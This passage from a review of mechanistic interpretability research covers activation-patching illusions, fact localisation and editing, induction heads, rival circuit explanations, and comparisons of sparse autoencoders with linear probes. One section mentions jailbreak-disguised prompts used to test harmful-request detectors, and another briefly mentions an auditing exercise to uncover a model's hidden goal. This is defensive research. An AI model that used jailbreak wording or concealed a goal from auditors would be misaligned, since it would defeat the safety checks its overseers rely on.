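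Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the MLP of layer 8, which sits between the heads that pass on the repeated name's position and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues applied *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to it and to the residual stream after layer 8. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's output as desired, here towards the wrong name. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. At 100%, they would be about equally likely.

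| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

In the MLP, one direction had a large effect but the whole activation had none in the intended direction, just as in the small network. Removing the disconnected part also removed most of the effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers can't read.)

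The most persuasive result comes from a null model of the kind used against saliency maps. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. So finding such a direction is not evidence of what the MLP has learned. They expect similar directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, which would make the problem very common.

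### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several of the researchers who developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They objected to the word "illusion" and argued that the test for it would also reject good explanations.

They applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the real one. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Patching with only the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the real direction looks like an illusion.

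The result depends on whether the vector is rescaled. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. If it is rescaled, the output is 5 and the real direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues do rescale, but mistakenly say this would make the apparent illusion larger. The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' example either, because the illusory direction also passes. The network has a single output, which only one direction affects, so removing the disconnected part always leaves that same direction. The small network is therefore a poor place to try out the test, though it illustrates the mechanism well.

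A better argument in the reply is that the small network has more than one correct description. Take the illusory direction $v$ and its mirror image, $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1, 0)$. The activation has the same value along both, but one contributes $+x$ to the output and the other $-x$. So the network can be described as computing

$$y = x - x + x,$$

and patching along $v$ replaces the first $x$. On this view the patch reveals a real part of the computation that another part normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues had conceded much of this. They showed that rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the real and illusory directions, and acknowledged that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true explanation.

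They still thought cancelling pairs were the less likely explanation for GPT-2, partly because strong features that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. That argument is a little weaker now. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to partly reverse what the layer before it added, even without ablation. But the cancellation is partial and happens between layers rather than within one MLP, and GPT-2 is one of the two families that don't show it.

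Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's actual prediction in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, so they would have called the search a failure. They pointed out that a 50% fall in the logit difference can be a tiny change in probability, such as from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 starts out very confident on this task, with a logit difference of about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% takes the odds from roughly 33 to 1 down to 6 or 7 to 1, which is a substantial change for one direction in one layer.

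Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also found illusory directions that changed the model's factual answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do little more than make the model give one particular answer.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found that the position of the repeated name was easy to change in the residual stream (70% of predictions) and hardly at all in the MLP (4%). Whether to call the MLP direction an illusion remains disputed. But the random-weights result still holds, and it shows that a direction isn't necessarily where a network represents something just because patching along it has the right effect. To draw that conclusion,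 researchers must assume that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, which is one of the assumptions Lin and Liu want papers to state. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and also checking any direction by other methods.

### Editing facts where they aren't stored

The same inference supported a well-known claim about where language models store facts. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a method for locating facts, and ROME, a method for changing them. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those activations must carry information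 about the fact.

On average, the largest effects were in the MLPs of early to middle layers, so Meng and colleagues edited facts there. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. The method works very well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this fact by fact. It traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers. It scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

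It didn't. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing layer 6 changed them anyway. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict the edit's success | Variation explained (%) |
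|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Layer edited | 94.7 |
| Both | 94.8 |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, and tracing has little to predict where nearly every edit succeeds.

But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Here the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as causal tracing. They also tested methods that edit five layers at once, the same number they restored in tracing, but tracing predicted editing success no better.

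Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation. They showed that in layers 20–35 of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. So ROME can probably change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that played no part in storing it. This doesn't count against ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is meant to change the model.

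These results overturn the claim that successful editing confirms where a fact is stored, at least for the two models tested, the larger of which had 6 billion parameters. The tracing results still hold. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to find where activations carry information about a fact, and they credit it with showing that the MLPs matter most at the last word of the subject. But this doesn't establish that the fact is stored in those layers' weights, or show which layer to edit.

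### Induction heads and two meanings of in-context learning

Sometimes the intervention is sound but the measurement doesn't match the claim. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the current word is "Harry", the head finds the earlier "Harry" and raises the probability of "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads are the main mechanism of *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its weights.

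"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small transformers, this measure improved just as induction heads formed during training, and ablating those heads made it worse. But most people use "in-context learning" more specifically, to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", for example, the model should answer "small". The copying that induction heads do won't help much here, because the right answer isn't in the prompt.

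Later research found another kind of head, the *function vector head*, that seems better suited to this. It carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this representation to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

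At first both kinds seemed to matter, as earlier studies had found for induction heads. But the two kinds are related. Few heads were in the top 2% for both, but a typical head of either kind scored higher than 90–95% of all heads on the measure used to identify the other kind. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, ablating induction heads but sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

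The ranking reversed with the older measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. These results are therefore consistent with Olsson and colleagues' experiments, which measured something other than learning a task from examples.

The older measure had already given an odd result. Olsson and colleagues noticed that ablating most other heads seemed to *increase* in-context learning. They suggested that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. When ablation damages the first ability, the model relies more on the second, so the score rises even though the model has become worse.

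The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on tasks learned from examples, so it isn't surprising that removing them harms such tasks, even though the test used different tasks from the selection. They selected induction heads only by how those heads attend to repeated random tokens. This difference in selection doesn't explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones, and that result is the stronger evidence against the original claim.

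These results narrow the claim in two ways. In larger models, induction heads help predict later tokens in a text but contribute little to learning a task from examples. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for learning from examples, so the original claim may hold better for models close in size to those in which Olsson and colleagues did much of their detailed work.

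Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads also help the network learn function vector heads, which are more complex. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many of them had started out as induction heads. Testing the speculation would require suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function vector heads still form, because ablating a finished model can't show whether one kind of head helped the other form.

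## Small networks where rival explanations can be checked

Nobody knows for certain how a large language model computes its answers, so researchers can only compare one imperfect test of an explanation with another. They can check explanations more directly in two kinds of network. Some are so small that a computer can test every possible circuit. Others have a mechanism that researchers chose in advance, so they know what a correct explanation should look like. Experiments on both kinds show that rival explanations can pass the usual tests equally well.

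### Two explanations that pass the same tests

Suppose a network has three hidden units, which hold the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and it outputs their sum. One researcher proposes that the network first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. Another proposes that it first computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$.

They run the network on (1, 2, 3) and patch in activations from a run on (10, 20, 30). The first researcher thinks the first two units hold $a+b$, so she patches those and predicts an output of 30 + 3 = 33. The network gives 10 + 20 + 3 = 33. The second patches the last two units and predicts 1 + 50 = 51, and the network gives 1 + 20 + 30 = 51. Both predictions would be right for any other numbers too. Both explanations involve all three units, so a faithfulness test can't separate them either. A third explanation, that the network adds all three numbers at once, passes the same tests.

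This is *non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help.

### Every explanation of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations of a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to break XOR down into simpler logic gates, such as "A or B" and "not both", and assign each gate to particular neurons.

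They first tried the possible circuits one by one and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. Then they worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under patching. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

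As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading.

The larger counts make the problem look worse than it is. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the formulas that passed the patching test, which were four out of 56. Two of them are

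$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big),$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". These use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1 and which as 0. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and they only add a redundant step to the first two. Most people would call this one algorithm, or at most two. Its location was still ambiguous, however, because either of two neurons could serve as the "A or B" gate.

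Patching also rules out far more explanations than the other criteria. Across networks of this size, an average of 2.7 algorithms and 9.9 placements passed the patching test, compared with about 107,000 interpretations of circuits that reproduced the output. Showing that a circuit gives the right answers in isolation, which is roughly what many faithfulness scores measure, is therefore the weakest evidence for a mechanism.

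### Matrices or cosets

Researchers have also disagreed about how a small network works without looking for rival explanations. A permutation of five cards is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 such permutations. Given two permutations, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Mathematicians call a set with an operation like this a *group*. The network has one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs.

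Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Hours on a clock are an easy example. Let $\rho(k)$ be the matrix that rotates the plane by $k$ hours, or $30k$ degrees. Rotating by 5 hours and then by 9 has the same effect as rotating by 2. To read off the answer, compare the product with each candidate $c$ using the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

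$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(5)\,\rho(9)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right) = 2\cos\left(30^\circ \times (14 - c)\right).$$

This is 2 for the right answer, $c = 2$, and at most 1.73 for any other hour. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for permutations has the same steps. The network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices and scores every possible answer by the trace.

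Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for their explanation. In the network they studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the product matrix ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm. But in most neurons, the matching part made up only 11.3% of the variation, and the separate matrices for the two inputs accounted for about 77%. They worked out the multiplication explicitly only for representations in which each matrix is a single number.

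Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond that simplest case. According to them, each neuron helps to answer a simple question about where a card goes. One neuron, for example, tests whether the combined permutation moves the card in slot 5 to slot 1. It adds two numbers, one for each permutation:

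| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the first permutation moves the card from slot 5 to this slot | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if the second permutation moves the card from this slot to slot 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first permutation moves the card from slot 5 to slot 2, and the second moves whatever is in slot 2 to slot 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. The sum is zero exactly when the card ends up in slot 1. Whether the card from slot 5 ends up in slot 1 is one of 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and ending slots, and their answers together identify the combined permutation. The permutations that move the card from slot 5 to the same slot form a *coset*, and each neuron's input depends only on which cosets the two permutations belong to.

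The network's ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, so a neuron gives the same output for a negative sum as for a true zero. Other neurons with the signs reversed compensate for this. Stander and colleagues reasoned that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value would make each neuron a clean detector by itself. When they did so, the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The result is impressive because changing a trained network's basic operation would normally damage it, and the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect an improvement.

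### What each side got right

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in every network they examined. Their explanation is easiest to picture with four cards and a tetrahedron whose corners are labelled with the four slots. Each permutation of the cards matches a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way, and a matrix describes that rotation or reflection. The network's weights record how far along some fixed direction a given corner lands.

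These values come from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They depend only on which corner's position the chosen corner moves to, which gives the cosets that Stander and colleagues found. With five cards, the same construction works in four dimensions. Cosets alone would allow any five numbers in a row of the table above, but the matrix structure requires the five to add up to zero, and they do.

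The combined account also solved a puzzle left by Chughtai and colleagues. Two of the representations for five cards use matrices of the same size, but networks learned one of them much more often. Wu and colleagues showed that the one learned more often needs only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

Both earlier claims should therefore be narrowed. Chughtai and colleagues correctly identified the matrices in the weights, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the network multiplies them in a separate step. Stander and colleagues correctly described what individual neurons respond to, but their claim to "completely reverse engineer" the network was too strong, because they didn't explain why the neurons use these particular values or how the outputs combine to favour the right answer.

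### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues needed to show that their explanation wasn't just a third one that fit. They used *compact proofs*, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input.

The proof starts from an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. A program calculates the margin by which this network favours the right answer, then an upper limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. The share of inputs for which this holds is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

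Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five cards. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while a proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It gave no guarantee for about half, and inspection showed that many of these networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked some necessary neurons. A proof based only on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

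The successes are strong evidence, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to yield a valid and nearly perfect guarantee. The failures are weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues had to translate the coset explanation into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation can't fit, and the results went in the same direction. This suggests that the interventions would have seemed to confirm the coset explanation even where it was false.

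Compact proofs are unlikely to settle disputes about large models soon. Researchers developed the method on a tiny transformer, and even there, small unexplained errors accumulated from step to step and weakened the guarantee.

### Known circuits and misleading scores

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score would rate a better circuit higher if a search found one. Ten of their test cases came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known mechanisms. They replaced some connections in each known circuit with others, keeping its size the same, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. A score *misranks* a pair if it is higher for the circuit that matches fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts. Geng and colleagues call this a *recovery gap*, because a better search can't fix it.

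The worst results came from replacing the activations outside the circuit with zeros. In one InterpBench model, an altered circuit scored better than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons with zeros, and those altered circuits matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. With activations from other prompts, an altered circuit scored better in only 1.1% of comparisons. But Geng and colleagues always used activations from other prompts when they counted matching answers, which puts zeros at a disadvantage. As with the indirect-object circuit, the result depended on the intervention.

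The fairer test uses activations from other prompts for both measurements. Geng and colleagues ran it on circuits that four automated methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models. The score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. These errors were modest, since the circuit the score preferred matched fewer answers by less than 2 percentage points on average.

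The researchers attribute the misrankings to the test changing the activations around each circuit. To check this, they restored some of the original activations outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and the reversals held on new prompts. However, the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result would be more informative if we also knew how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

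Their data also contain a clear sign of non-identifiability. One automated method, EAP-IG, found 25 to 30 different circuits for each InterpBench model. On average, these circuits matched the model's answers 99.7% to 100% of the time, which in all ten models was at least as often as the true circuit did. At most one of the circuits found for each model can be the true one, and a researcher could not identify it from the circuits' behaviour.

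### Agents that redo published analyses

A published explanation can also be incomplete in ways that only show up when someone repeats the work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 repeat the analysis of six published circuits. The agent received the list of components for each circuit, designed its own experiments and described what each component did. The researchers planned to grade the agent against the human explanations, but some of the disagreements came from flaws in those explanations.

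One attention head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The head may still behave as described on the sentences in the original study, so this result narrows the label's scope more than it refutes the label. In another circuit, several heads labeled "value fetcher" did not consistently fetch the value.

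When the agent agreed with the published explanations, its agreement was weaker evidence than it seems. Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory when asked directly. Scrambling the experimental results lowered its accuracy on that circuit only once the results were mostly noise.

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't rely on human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored published groupings of heads by how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The human labels group heads better than chance, but heads with the same label are far from interchangeable.

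### Larger models and the need for a unique answer

A network with six hidden neurons that computes one logic gate may tell us little about a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of rival explanations might disappear at larger scales, though they think someone would have to show why. One of their own results supports this possibility, since the number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do many things with its neurons, so it may also allow fewer explanations.

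The evidence from real language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the first step alone often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was much more common when the model was unsure of its answer. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so the two subsets may be parts of one mechanism, each large enough to change the answer when the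 model is unsure.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a sufficiently narrow question can have a unique answer. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the indirect-object task, counting a set only if patching it succeeds more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 Small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their seeds, needed two, and in each of them only one pair of the 144 heads was enough. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five needed three heads. So the answer is unique only for a given test and threshold, and it doesn't carry over to another model with the same abilities.

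Perhaps explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. In the network that adds three numbers, it makes no practical difference which pair it adds first. But an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling the circuit responsible needs to know about every circuit sufficient to produce it, because any that remain could still do so.

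## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

An engineer with a specific task can often judge whether an explanation is useful without knowing whether it is the only correct one. If the task is to flag dangerous requests, she can measure whether the explanation helps her catch more of them than the simplest alternative would. Several groups made such comparisons for SAEs in 2025, and the SAEs usually did worse than the simpler methods.

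### Accurate descriptions that don't help

An SAE can do worse than a simpler method even if the description of every latent is accurate. Suppose one latent is active on mentions of weapons and another on mentions of poison. A student writing about medieval sieges will activate the first, and someone who asks how to frighten a neighbour into moving may activate neither. Detecting harmful requests requires a particular combination of activations, and an auto-interpretability score doesn't measure whether the dictionary can provide that combination. Even the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored well. Training a linear probe is a search for such a combination. The probe doesn't provide an explanation, but it takes little compute to train and has access to the original activations, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

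There was still a reasonable argument for SAEs. A probe with thousands of inputs can pick up accidental cues in its training data, such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE latents has fewer chances to do this, so it might work better on unfamiliar text.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this argument on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful prompts with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They also made some prompts harmless without removing the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the harder test had 3,850 from other sources,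 with jailbreaks and harmless framings that did not appear in training.

A linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. This is the opposite of what the argument implied. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

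The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These scored about 0.002 lower than ordinary probes on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. So the SAE had discarded information that was useful mainly for classifying unfamiliar prompts.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could at best have tied with it, and we can't infer much about harder tasks from this result. The cause of the gap is also unclear. The SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or "harmful intent" may depend on too many of the labellers' judgements for any small set of latents to capture. But Smith and colleagues point out that if the concept were that fuzzy, it would be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

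The latents also helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompt was active on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed such differences before running the comparison, and they doubt they would have noticed this one with linear probes alone. Cleaning the data also benefited the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

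### A toolkit with and without SAEs

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a simple classifier to those.

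If researchers try enough SAE probes, some will beat the baseline by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone choosing from a toolkit of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they did the same with SAE probes added to the toolkit. Where validation scores would poorly predict test scores, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

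| Condition | Range tested | Compared with | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Toolkit | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Toolkit | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | Toolkit | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half flipped | Logistic regression | No average gain |
| Changed text | 8 datasets | Logistic regression | Often worse |

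With plenty of data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. An extra method can lower the test score because it sometimes scores best in validation by luck. In the harder conditions, SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks, again with no average benefit.

The latents' descriptions partly explain the poor results on changed text. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with the language changed for the test. The eight latents that best separated the training examples included one for living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the eight by relevance and kept only the top one, the AUROC on the changed text rose by 0.024. It rose by 0.052 on a second task, while a third seemed to require all eight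 latents.

Some earlier evidence for SAEs weakened too. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes didn't consistently beat an ordinary probe that learns which parts of the prompt to attend to. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing like this once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also co-wrote the DeepMind post, so the two studies aren't fully independent. But any bias probably favored SAEs, since the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win".

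### Steering a model

*AxBench* (2025) compared methods for detecting whether a concept is present in a text and for *steering* a model, which means changing its activations or instructions so that its output features the concept. For some of the texts, a language model had to include a concept in its answers while trying not to copy words from the concept's definition, which makes the concept harder to detect by matching keywords. To steer with an SAE, a researcher might increase the activation of a latent for cake while the model writes. A simpler method is to ask for cake in the prompt.

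Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best ways to detect a concept was also one of the simplest. This method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the difference as a direction. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal. They used labelled data to choose and describe the latents, and their SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. This suggests that the dictionaries already contained useful directions and that the difficulty in the original comparison was finding the right latent for each concept. That narrows the negative result on steering. But SAEs were appealing because they need no labels, and a user who has labelled data could also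 fine-tune the model directly, an approach that had come second to prompting.

### Locating a variable

In the tasks above, people already know what they want to detect or produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets up a benchmark closer to the original purpose of interpretability, which is to find where a network represents the steps of a computation. Given "12 + 9 =", for example, a model might represent whether to carry a one. Each method selects features of an activation as the ones that hold that variable, and the benchmark tests the selection by replacing their values with those from another sum.

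DAS, the supervised direction search that Makelov and colleagues had criticised, did best, but it had an advantage because its training rewards almost the same thing that the benchmark measures. SAE latents did no better than what *MIB* calls neurons, meaning the individual numbers in the activation vector. This result counts more against SAEs than losing to DAS does, because researchers train SAEs expecting the latents to be better units than those numbers.

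The other half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It deals with an ambiguity in faithfulness scores: whether a circuit that outperforms the full model should count as better or worse than one that matches it. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

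If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size, its CPR would be 1.2, better than the 1.0 for an exact match, but its CMD would be 0.2, worse than the ideal of 0. CPR suits researchers who want to know what helps a model do a task, and CMD suits those who want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Some methods clearly outperformed others in both halves of the benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign of real progress in the field. Their result is evidence against SAEs, but not against interpretability in general.

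### Replies in defence of SAEs

These comparisons overturn the claim that SAE latents generally work better than simple methods for classifying text, at least for the SAEs and models tested. The same claim about steering remains disputed because of Jørgensen and Hansen's result. In both cases, the claim was more of an expectation than a published finding. Kantamneni and colleagues identified only three earlier papers where SAEs helped with a practical task, and each studied a single example.

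Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He argued that they test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that generalise better. If such classifiers don't work better, he said, that is a limitation of interpretability as a whole. He would prefer a test in which people read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use. The "living room" experiment was a small version of this that used a language model instead of people, and it gave modest gains on two of three tasks.

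One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He said he had also lost confidence because other practical tests had failed and the successes seemed niche. This is a fair reason to expect less of SAEs, but it doesn't answer Marks's point about what the probing experiments measure.

Another commenter suggested that the model may have its own concept that overlaps heavily with what people call harmful intent but isn't quite the same. A probe trained on human labels would learn the human concept, while an SAE might correctly find the model's. The SAE would then score worse even though it represented the model more accurately. The commenter proposed testing this by predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human label.

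None of the comparisons contradicts the claim that SAEs help people form hypotheses. An SAE can draw attention to something nobody thought to look for, like the question marks. But simple methods do well here too, so SAEs may not be the best tool even for this. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. In an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal, Marks and his colleagues found that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. Marks had also used SAE latents to remove gender cues from a classifier that predicts people's occupations, and he acknowledged that deleting gendered words worked well too.

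### Changes of priority at the laboratories

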